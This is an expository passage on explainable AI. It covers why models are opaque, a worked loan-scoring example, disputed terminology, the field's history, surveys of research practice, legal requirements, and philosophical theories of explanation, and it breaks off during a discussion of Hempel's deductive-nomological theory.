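# Explaining AI systems: what the research field studies, why explanation is an unusual object of research, and the processes it involves

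## Opaque AI systems and the vocabulary of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. These systems range from small statistical models that score loan applicants to language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Computer scientists do most of the work, drawing on psychology, philosophy and law. People want explanations for different reasons. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank turned them down, an engineer is looking for a fault, and a regulator has to check that a decision was lawful. The field exists largely because of machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Often not even the developers can readily say how such a model arrives at a particular answer.

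### Readable numbers, opaque models

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training usually starts from random weights. A program compares the network's output with the right answer for some examples, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights, and repeats this many times. This procedure doesn't require any weight to represent something that people have a word for.

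Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and, with enough patience, calculate the output on paper, but they still wouldn't know why the network produced that output. The effect of a single weight depends on what earlier units respond to and how later units use the result. There are also a lot of weights, since connecting each of 1,000 units to each of another 1,000 takes a million of them.

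Opacity may not be specific to neural networks. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) starts from the axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones, such as Newton's law of gravitation, only in size. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, also become harder to understand as they grow. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) observes that many readers can follow a drawing of a shallow tree but need an algorithm to pick out the relevant part of a larger one. Size is probably not the only thing that matters, though. The quantities in Newton's law have names, such as mass and distance, and Gambhir and colleagues count the meaning that people can attach to a model's parts among the things that make its behaviour easy to approximate.

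Secrecy, as well as complexity, can prevent a person from seeing how a decision came about. Sokol and Flach, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguish proprietary systems, which may be perfectly clear to their makers, from systems too complex for any human to comprehend. Gambhir and colleagues class common commercial language models as black boxes because users have no access to their internal workings. People who lack technical skill can also misread a model even when they can see all of it. Sokol and Flach report a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training saw a drawing of a decision tree and wrongly took the question at the top to concern the most important feature.

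Secrecy, a reader's lack of skill and complexity can each make a system opaque, and they need different remedies. Disclosure fixes only secrecy, since readers who are given a network's weights still have to make sense of the numbers. Teaching or a plainer presentation helps people who lack the skill. Most technical work on explanation addresses complexity, which can stop even a skilled person with full access from following how a system works. One system can have all three problems at once, to different degrees for different people, so Sokol and Flach treat opacity as a spectrum that depends on the observer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers who are critical of the field, likewise distinguishes what is opaque to developers, to experts in the subject and to ordinary users. From here on, a black-box model means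 a model whose workings its audience cannot follow, even if that audience can read every parameter.

Some complaints that seem to be about an algorithm's opacity are about whether its decisions are reasonable, lawful or moral. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of problems, which includes two of this kind alongside confidentiality and complexity. In the first, an algorithm uses information that is rationally justifiable but still decides unreasonably. In the second, people may understand quite well how the algorithm works but want to know how it is consistent with the law or with morality. More insight into the model will not settle either complaint, although it may help someone to make it.

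### A loan model to check by hand

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no facts. *A* is 1 for a steady income, *B* is 1 for low debt, *C* is 1 for a long credit history, and each is 0 otherwise. The formula is

score = 20 + 30*A* + 10*C* + 30*AB*

and the bank approves at 70 or more. Everyone starts with 20 points. A steady income adds 30 and a long history adds 10. Low debt has no term of its own: the product *AB* equals 1 only when *A* and *B* are both 1, so low debt earns its 30 points only for someone who also has a steady income. With three facts there are eight possible applicants.

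| Steady income (*A*) | Low debt (*B*) | Long credit history (*C*) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approve |

The bank lends to exactly those applicants who have both a steady income and low debt. A long credit history adds 10 to any applicant's score but never changes a decision. A decision tree for this rule could test income first and debt second, and a lay reader would conclude that income matters more, which is the misreading that Bell and colleagues found. But a tree that tests debt first gives the same eight decisions. Income and low debt do affect the score differently, since income adds points without low debt and low debt adds none without income, but a tree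 of the decisions doesn't show this.

The loan model is also a small neural network. When *A* and *B* are 0 or 1, the product *AB* equals *A* + *B* − 1 with any negative result replaced by zero, which is the kind of calculation a unit in a network performs. The model therefore has a single internal unit, plus direct connections from income and credit history to the score. People can follow it because they can name the combination the unit detects, steady income together with low debt. In a network with a million units, the arithmetic in each unit is just as simple, but people lack names for what the units detect.

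### The parts of an explanation

The applicant with a steady income, high debt and a long credit history scores 60 and is refused. The refusal is the explanandum, the thing to be explained. An explanandum can also be a model's general behaviour (why does this bank never lend to people without a steady income?) or an internal mechanism, such as what the single unit responds to. The explanans is the information that explains it. For this applicant, it might be that their debt is high and that with low debt they would have scored 90. The explainer is the person, tool or AI system that gives the explanation, and the recipient is the person who receives it. Most of the literature calls the recipient the explainee.

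The same explanans will not suit every recipient. An auditor may be satisfied with the formula, while the applicant probably wants one sentence about debt. Explaining a model to a person involves several processes, from posing the question to using the answer, and each can fail separately.

The loan model is an interpretable model, meaning that its designer built it so that people can follow its decision logic directly. An explainer can read the explanation off the formula. For a black-box model, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model. For example, an analyst who cannot see the loan formula might only be able to submit applications. Starting from the refused applicant, the analyst changes one fact at a time. Taking away the steady income gives a score of 30, shortening the credit history gives 50, and lowering the debt gives 90.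 Only the change in debt turns the refusal into an approval, so the analyst correctly reports debt as the deciding factor for this applicant. However, the analyst has not discovered that low debt does not help without a steady income, because no trial combined low debt with an unsteady income.

A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's plausibility, the degree to which it convinces its recipient, from its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the system actually computes. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has a steady income, high debt and a short credit history, and who scores 50. A clerk who says the credit history is too short will probably satisfy the applicant, since banks do care about credit history. But with a long history the same applicant would have scored 60 and still been refused, so the clerk's explanation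 is plausible but unfaithful.

### Words without agreed definitions

The vocabulary for the goal of this work is much less settled. Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably without defining them. They also collect circular definitions, such as that something is explainable when we can interpret it. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) sorts the literature on "interpretability" and "explainability" into three camps. One holds that a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default, so interpretability comes first. Another holds that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The third uses the words interchangeably. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles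 on user studies, reports the same loose usage and lack of a unified definition. Zhong found no consensus even though ISO (2025), the international standards body, had published a technical specification on explainability and interpretability about a year earlier.

Careful sources can define "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US standards agency, uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which show how it reached a decision. It uses "interpretability" for the meaning of the output in its context, which shows why. Gambhir and colleagues use the terms in nearly the opposite way. For them, interpretability concerns a model's inner workings, and explainability is the ability to connect those workings with existing knowledge of the subject. Being able to read off the loan formula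 that low debt adds 30 points to a steady income therefore counts as explainability for NIST and interpretability for the physicists. A rule that requires an "interpretable" system could be about either its inner workings or the meaning of its output.

"Transparency" also has different definitions. NIST uses it to cover what happened in the system, including information about design decisions, training data and deployment. Afroogh and colleagues call a model transparent if its internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible, which gives "transparent" the same meaning as "interpretable".

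In this report, "interpretable" describes a model that people can follow directly. This is close to the position of Rudin, who, as Sokol and Flach report, would not apply the word to approximations of a black box. "Explanation" means an account of a system that an explainer gives to a recipient. "Transparency" means access, the opposite of secrecy. "Explainability" has no separate technical meaning here. The exception is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts and how they produce its behaviour, which keeps its established name although the networks it studies are not interpretable in this sense.

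### From expert systems to language models

Explanation was a research topic in AI long before deep learning. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on if-then rules that developers had drawn from human specialists. MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics, could show the rules behind a conclusion in readable English. When XPLAIN, which advised on drug therapy, requested a blood calcium level, the user could ask "Why?" and be told that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium before starting treatment.

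Producing such text was fairly easy because people could already read the rules, but the text mostly repeated them. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a MYCIN rule that an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. Doctors know of a fungus in the soil there. MYCIN's rules did not include this fact, so the program could cite the rule but not justify it. Explanations mattered a great deal to the intended users. In a ranking of fifteen abilities for medical systems that Johanna Moore and William Swartout discussed in 1988, explaining decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Doctors did not take up these systems, partly because the explanations were poor, but also because a consultation with MYCIN took twenty minutes and the wards had no computer terminals.

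Designers of later systems tried to fit explanations to the user, and some of these systems became tutoring programs. Research on explanation declined after the 1980s and continued in only a few specialities until machine learning revived it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave the revival its name and much of its momentum. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's briefing to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016, set out a plan that covered explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation. Gunning's update a year later, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), listed questions that users would have for a system, such as "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's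 Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues).

The European Union also adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016. Afroogh and colleagues credit it with a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions, which made explanation a compliance matter for companies, though how far any such right extends is a separate legal question. They also blame the DARPA programme for pushing post hoc methods into the mainstream and leaving interpretable models as an afterthought. If the programme had that effect, it was not obviously intended, since "Explainable Models" came first in the programme scope that Gunning presented.

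Two later developments changed what there was to explain and who could explain it. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for an approach that treats a trained network rather like a compiled computer program, which researchers take apart to learn how it works. Researchers applied it to image classifiers and then to language models. Language models also made it common for AI systems to explain themselves: a user can ask a chatbot for its reasons and get them in fluent prose. MYCIN also gave reasons on request, but it drew them from a recorded trace of the rules it had applied. A language model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the original answer.

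## What researchers in the field study

A loan applicant, an engineer and a regulator ask different questions about the same model, and research on explanation is similarly divided by question. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the field's methods by which of six questions they answer. Two of the questions are about the data, two are about the model and two are about its decisions.

| Subject | Karimi's questions | One kind of method | A question about the loan model |
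|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | Clustering, which sorts cases into groups of similar ones | Do applicants with a steady income usually have low debt as well? |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one input | How many points is low debt worth on average? |
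| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it differ for another input? | Counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the output | What would have got this applicant a loan? |

Answering the question about data requires records of actual applicants, which the loan formula doesn't contain. The answer may depend more on who applies to the bank than on how the bank scores them. Karimi's own example of a data question is "Why are most successful applicants male?"

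Answers about the model can depend on the data too. Low debt earns its 30 points only if the applicant also has a steady income, so it adds 15 points on average when half of the applicants have a steady income. At a bank where every applicant has a steady income, low debt adds an average of 30 points under the same formula.

Some questions are about a single decision, such as why an applicant with an unsteady income, high debt and a long credit history was refused a loan. This applicant scores 30. A steady income alone would raise the score to 60, which is not enough for a loan, and low debt alone would leave it at 30. Both changes together would raise it to 90, which is enough, so a counterfactual explanation has to mention both.

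The groups overlap. Karimi puts LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods, in the model group, but they would fit equally well under decisions because each is typically used to estimate how much each feature contributed to a single output. The review by Zhang and colleagues lists a different set of user questions ("how", "why", "why not", "what if", "how to" and "what else"), most of which concern decisions. Karimi mainly aims to show that all six questions in the classification are about cause and effect, but the classification is useful either way.

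### What machine learning papers contain

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to count what machine learning researchers actually produce. They searched abstracts from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for "explainable", "interpretable" and the related nouns. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that mainly claimed to study the explainability of machine learning models, and to answer a fixed set of twenty yes-or-no questions about the resulting 617 papers. They date the sample to 2023–2024, although their figures by venue include ICLR 2025. They used the language model only to record what the papers claimed, not to judge whether the work was sound.

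Most of the papers, 77%, proposed a new method. Only 11% formally defined the goal of their explanations. About 20% emphasised theory, but the theory usually dealt with side issues. When researchers tested their explanations, they mostly tested faithfulness. They claimed to do so in 56% of papers and included a user study in 11%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked the same questions about papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

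| Share of explanation papers | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal definition | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Claim to test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Include a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Topic: concept-based explanation | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Topic: mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Topic: feature attribution | 18% | 23% | 9% |
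| Topic: data attribution | 2–3% | 0% | 4% |

Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour using concepts people recognise, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. This category includes work on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into parts they may be able to name. Data attribution traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it. The topics overlap, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders also present themselves as mechanistic interpretability. Papers in the main sample applied their methods to images (46%) more often than to text (26%), and hardly ever to speech.

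To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Errors on this scale can't explain the gap between 77% and 11%, but the gap between 19% and 18% is not meaningful, and the 11% figures could be well off. The question about definitions covered only formal mathematical definitions of interpretability or explainability, so a paper with a precise objective for one kind of explanation might not have counted. The figures for CVPR and ACL are rougher still, because Moshkovitz and colleagues report 79 and 108 relevant papers, but the percentages in the table only fit samples of about 26 and 56.

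For another count of user studies, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had carried one out. This is best read as a lower bound, because the search looked for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five tested explanations with users. The share evidently depends a lot on which papers one counts and how one searches, but in all of these counts the large majority of papers have no user study.

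### What people who use the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people with direct experience of explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. They received 43 responses and excluded nine from people who had used only interpretable models. The other 34 respondents could choose several answers to most questions.

Twenty of the 34 users wanted to understand patterns in data, twenty wanted to increase trust and eighteen wanted to debug or improve a model. Only three were trying to comply with regulations. Feature attribution was by far the most popular approach. Twenty-four had used it, and they named sixteen different techniques. Ten had used concept-based explanations and four had used mechanistic interpretability. The conference papers have nearly the reverse emphasis, with more work on each of the last two approaches than on feature attribution. That could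 mean research takes time to reach users, or that much of it was never meant for them.

Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (eighteen) or because it was popular (sixteen) than because rigorous research supported it (ten). To check whether the explanations were correct, fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, thirteen ran sanity checks, twelve used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Matching expectations makes an explanation plausible, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

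Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Still, 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that some people in an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues were enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstood.

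Each of the 34 respondents accounts for about three percentage points. Of them, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the results apply more to researchers who use these methods than to banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. They may be right, but the survey can't show this because they didn't ask respondents why they had not used a metric. Respondents who lacked time or didn't know the options would have given the same answers.

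### Methods before objectives

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from the two surveys that the field has "inverted the natural research order" by developing methods before settling what the methods were for and how to tell whether they worked. They group the missing groundwork into four challenges, concerning definitions, properties, evaluation and applications.

Suppose that a tool for explaining the loan model gives debt an importance of 0.6 for a refused applicant. Nobody can check that number unless the tool's developers define "importance". A counterfactual explanation has a definite objective, which is to find the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and anyone can test it by resubmitting the changed application. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactuals as a good example for this reason. They also critic ​ize settings with no clear meaning. For instance, a user of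 LIME has to choose how large a neighbourhood of similar cases to examine, but it isn't clear what aspect of the explanation this choice should control.

Even a well-defined explanation may lack the properties its recipient needs. If a bank's model uses age, telling an applicant that the bank would have lent to someone ten years younger could be perfectly faithful to the model but useless as advice. In a medical example from Moshkovitz and colleagues, an image explanation may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found, yet add nothing about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. They think faithfulness is usually necessary, but that researchers must also specify which other properties each use requires.

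On evaluation, they complain that researchers improve scores on automated metrics without finding out whether better scores help anyone. They propose treating each metric as a hypothesis about a particular task. If short explanations are supposed to help loan officers catch mistakes, researchers should first test this with loan officers, and only then use shortness as a stand-in for further studies.

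In applications, the challenge is to connect an explanation to something its recipient can do. A developer who learns that a model relies on the wrong feature can retrain it, but a loan officer cannot. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify who may change what, and how a correction would reach the model.

They turn all this into a checklist for papers with five requirements:

- a precise definition of the goal
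- claims that some experiment could refute
- a test of faithfulness that fits the stated goal
- a concrete real-world use
- an evaluation with people in the intended setting, or a validated substitute

They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five, but cite existing work that meets each one separately.

Researchers have made similar complaints before. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 earlier papers, most of them surveys, and found that 23 called for more formal definitions and measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that researchers already know about the problem and blame its persistence on a mismatch between what explanations are for and how researchers test and deploy them.

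Their count of papers is only modest evidence for the claim about the order of research, because new methods would also outnumber definitions in a field that had settled its definitions long ago. The disagreements they describe are better evidence. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Both would be hard to understand if researchers had agreed on what they were measuring.

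One of the three objections that Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss is that it is too early for foundations. Many existing methods are broken or misleading, the objectors argue, so it might be better to drop them and explore new ones than to build a theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations could be goals and standards for future methods rather than theorems about existing ones. This seems right, and it leaves room for the exploration that the objectors want.

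Another objection is that ad hoc methods help people now, while foundational work may take years. They reply that long-term work may bring larger gains. This reply is weaker because it is a prediction, and their own survey gives the objection some support, since most respondents said the methods had helped.

One objection to starting explanation research with theory is that theory often comes last in machine learning. Researchers found the architectures and algorithms of deep learning by trial and error, and theorists are still trying to explain why they work. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see whether a new technique made better predictions. Explanation research has no comparable score, they argue, so trial and error may just produce more methods. Such a score probably does exist for some narrow tasks, since researchers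 can measure whether an explanation helps an engineer find a planted fault, but success there may not carry over to other uses.

They also criticise only methods that claim to be useful to some group of people. They exempt research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding, which could include much of the work on mechanistic interpretability. Their main target is post hoc methods, which they distinguish from interpretable models. Yet the language model classed about half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanation. The percentages therefore cover a broader body of work than their criticism does.

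### What counts as a result

The survey of papers covered machine learning conferences, and researchers in other disciplines look for different things. Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant, "With low debt, you would have got the loan." A machine learning researcher would want a method that finds such statements reliably. A typical result is an algorithm with either a proof that it always finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision or a comparison in which it outperforms older algorithms. About three quarters of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted included a comparison with existing methods.

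Human-computer interaction researchers study how people use technology, so their results are usually findings about the applicant. They ask whether the sentence helps people work out what to do next and whether it works better than a chart. Zhang and colleagues list trust, satisfaction, understanding and performance on a task among the measures in such research. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another, as when an applicant likes it but learns nothing from it. Studies with people can also provide weak evidence. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations just asked participants whether something was explainable, or compared a new explanation with an obviously bad one. Thirteen of the 128 papers with human evaluations did not report how many people took part.

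In philosophy, a result can be a distinction or an argument, with no experiment. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examined what well-known methods assume about whether explanations exist and how people can know them. Four of the methods are technically similar, in that they all work backwards through a neural network to map the parts of an image that mattered, but Mattioli and colleagues place them in four different schools of thought. They classify the simplest, which reads the explanation directly off the network's mathematics, as logical positivist, and another, whose inventors justified it largely by how sensible its maps looked, as interpretivist. They conclude that comparing methods from different schools may be difficult or even meaningless. Their labels are open to dispute, and they accept that the boundaries are not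 always clear, but an engineer who wants to rank the four methods on one benchmark would have to answer their argument. Counts of tested methods leave out work like this. Suh and colleagues excluded philosophical arguments as off topic, which was reasonable for their purpose.

For lawyers, the main issue is what the bank must tell the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on this in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have led to a different result.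 A bank that sent our applicant only the loan formula would probably fall short, even though the formula is complete and correct. The sentence about low debt is much closer to the kind of explanation the court described. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Requirements for explanations also vary within the law. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of people who manage others' affairs. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods do not fully meet the demands of any area, especially on correctness. Some researchers try to translate between the disciplines. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI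 Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into demands for faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity, and ranks methods by how well they might comply.

Part of what lawyers want may be impossible to translate in this way. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed fourteen experts on the regulation and design of AI systems, whom they found partly through their own networks. Drawing on the interviews, they distinguish descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, which concerns the reasons and rules that justify its decisions and use. The loan formula describes how the bank reaches a refusal, but not why people without a steady income should never get a loan. An applicant needs that reason to challenge the policy. One expert remarked that "the different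 disciplines are not talking to each other", and some who knew the legal procedures for appeal well had never come across "contestability", the design researchers' term for people's ability to challenge automated decisions.

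## What kind of thing an explanation is

Suppose a bank sends a refused applicant its full scoring formula, and the applicant cannot make sense of it. On a realist view, the bank has still explained the refusal, because explanation is a relation between what explains and what is explained, and it holds whoever is listening. On a pragmatic view it hasn't, because whether something is an explanation also depends on the recipient, their purpose and the context. A realist can therefore test an explanation by comparing it with the model, while a pragmatist also has to find out whether it helped the recipient.

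### Explanation with and without a listener

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue for the pragmatic view. Their main example of realism is the philosopher Robert Nozick, who assumed that there is a relation of correct explanation. In this relation, nothing explains itself; if X explains Y, then Y does not explain X; and if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z. The relation also covers explanations that nobody has found yet.

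Besold and Uckelman object that Nozick neither argues for these properties nor specifies what sort of thing the relation connects, and they suggest counterexamples. In set theory, Zorn's lemma and the axiom of choice each imply the other, and which one seems to explain the other may depend on which a person learned first. Explanations can also weaken over a long chain. A fall in house prices might explain a bank's losses, the losses might explain its strict cut-off, and the cut-off helps to explain a refusal, but few applicants would accept house prices as the explanation. This example isn't decisive, since a realist can answer that house prices do help to explain the refusal and that the applicant wasn't asking about them.

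A better objection is that Nozick's account cannot separate explanations from other reasons. Besold and Uckelman list five answers to the question "Why is that car red?" The answers are that the car reflects light of certain wavelengths, that someone painted it red, that no one painted it blue, that red is the owner's favourite colour, and that the dealer had only red cars. All of these could be true at once. The answer about wavelengths suits a physics class, but it would not help someone surprised that a friend had bought a red car.

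Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason is an explanation in a given context only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. Telling an applicant that the algorithm produced a "no" fails because, like "because I said so", it gives them no information they can act on. Besold and Uckelman are less consistent about truth. They call the story that Zeus causes thunder a poor explanation, although by their own condition it arguably isn't an explanation at all.

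Some of Besold and Uckelman's conclusions go further than their argument needs. They hold that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's knowledge is private. Taken literally, this would mean that no regulator could check a bank's letters. But teachers check whether pupils have understood a lesson by setting them a new problem, and a bank could test its letters in much the same way. Besold and Uckelman also require an AI system's explanation to leave users feeling that their search is over. An applicant who receives a clear and correct sentence about debt, but suspects discrimination and keeps asking, would then not have received an explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, more sensibly holds that some dependence on context is useful or even necessary but that radical dependence goes too far.

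In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) are closer to the realists. They hold that an account explains something if it maps accurately onto the world in one of several established ways, whether or not anybody understands it. They point out that, on most current theories, understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, so an account that nobody understands may still explain something. But they reject an extreme form of realism in which explanations are the physical mechanisms themselves, and so can't be right or wrong.

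Much of the disagreement goes away if the raw findings about a system are given a separate name, explanatory information. The listener doesn't affect whether a finding is true of the loan model or relevant to the refusal, but does affect which findings the bank should give and how it should word them. Besold and Uckelman accept that a realist relation between events can be part of what makes an explanation good. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "explained". A realist would say that the bank that posted its formula has explained the refusal badly, while a pragmatist would say that it hasn't explained it yet.

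### Testing a definition

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions and combined them into one that they hope technical standards can build on. In their definition, an explanation is a piece of information that helps a representative understand an explanandum (the thing to be explained) in a given context and with a given goal.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
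|---|---|---|
| *I* | A piece of information | "With low debt, you would have scored 90" |
| *R* | A typical member of the target group | An ordinary loan applicant |
| *X* | The explanandum | The refusal |
| *C* | The context | A letter that arrives after the decision |
| *θ* | The goal | Knowing what to change before applying again |

*R* is a typical applicant, not a particular one. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, also used a representative person, so that one driver who can't read a map symbol wouldn't disqualify an explanation that works for average drivers. Their definition required an explanation to make the representative understand. Leue and colleagues require only that it contribute to understanding, since people often need several exchanges before they understand something.

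The definition excludes some information that is true but irrelevant. For example, the fact that a long credit history adds 10 points to a score doesn't help an applicant with high debt see what to change, so by itself it isn't an explanation for that goal. It would be one if the goal were to audit how the bank uses credit history. However, the definition doesn't limit how much irrelevant information an explanation can include. A letter with one useful sentence about debt and twenty pages about the bank's savings accounts still contributes to understanding, so the whole letter counts as an explanation. Bohlender and Köhl likewise require an explanation to contain at least the relevant information, but set no maximum. "Contributes" is also a weak requirement. A glossary entry for "credit history" might help a reader understand the refusal a little, but few people would call it an explanation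 of the refusal.

Persuasive falsehoods are harder to classify. The clerk described earlier satisfied a refused applicant by blaming a short credit history, although a longer one would not have got them the loan. Bohlender and Köhl would not count this remark as an explanation, because they use "information" only for what is true and distinguish understanding something from merely feeling that one has understood it. Leue and colleagues' first definition includes neither restriction, so a reader who takes "information" and "understanding" loosely could count the remark as an explanation. They later tighten the definition to require "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to understanding.

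Both additions are useful. Suppose the clerk had said that a longer credit history would have added 10 points. This is provably correct, but it could lead an applicant to the same mistaken conclusion. A bank could detect the mistake by asking applicants whether a longer history would have got them the loan, but not by asking whether they were satisfied. Even a test of what people can do may mislead. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of an engineer who can apply a finished fix for a bug they were given without understanding the bug.

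But the tightened definition excludes too much. Leue and colleagues call an explanation correct if one can deduce it from provably correct models of the system and its context, and they concede that models of the context always simplify. Most of what people want to say about a large neural network would fail this standard. The new wording also makes "a wrong explanation" a contradiction in terms, so researchers would need another name for the plausible but unfaithful accounts they are trying to detect.

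The argument for the change rests largely on two invented traffic scenarios. In one, an emergency driver needs reliable directions through a junction. That is a good reason to want correct explanations, but not to deny that incorrect ones are explanations. Leue and colleagues already had a separate requirement, "explanation goodness", that combined correctness with measurable help, and it would have been simpler to require correctness only there.

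### Four theories and one refusal

Philosophers of science had proposed many theories of explanation before machine learning researchers took up the subject. Erasmus and colleagues apply four of the best known to AI. The theories differ in what connects the explanans to the explanandum. A refused credit application from someone with a steady income, high debt and a long credit history can illustrate the differences.

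In Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's deductive-nomological theory of 1948, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law or something like a law, and the deduction must fail without it. The loan formula and the cut-off can serve as laws here. The applicant has *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *C* = 1, so the score is 20 + 30 + 10 + 0 = 60. This is below the cut-off of 70, so the refusal follows.

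One problem with the theory is that it allows irrelevant premises. In a standard example, someone casts a spell on some salt and then explains that it dissolved because it was hexed and all hexed salt dissolves. Similarly, one could deduce the refusal from the true statement that the bank refuses everyone with high debt who applies on a Tuesday. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, but they still count it as an explanation.

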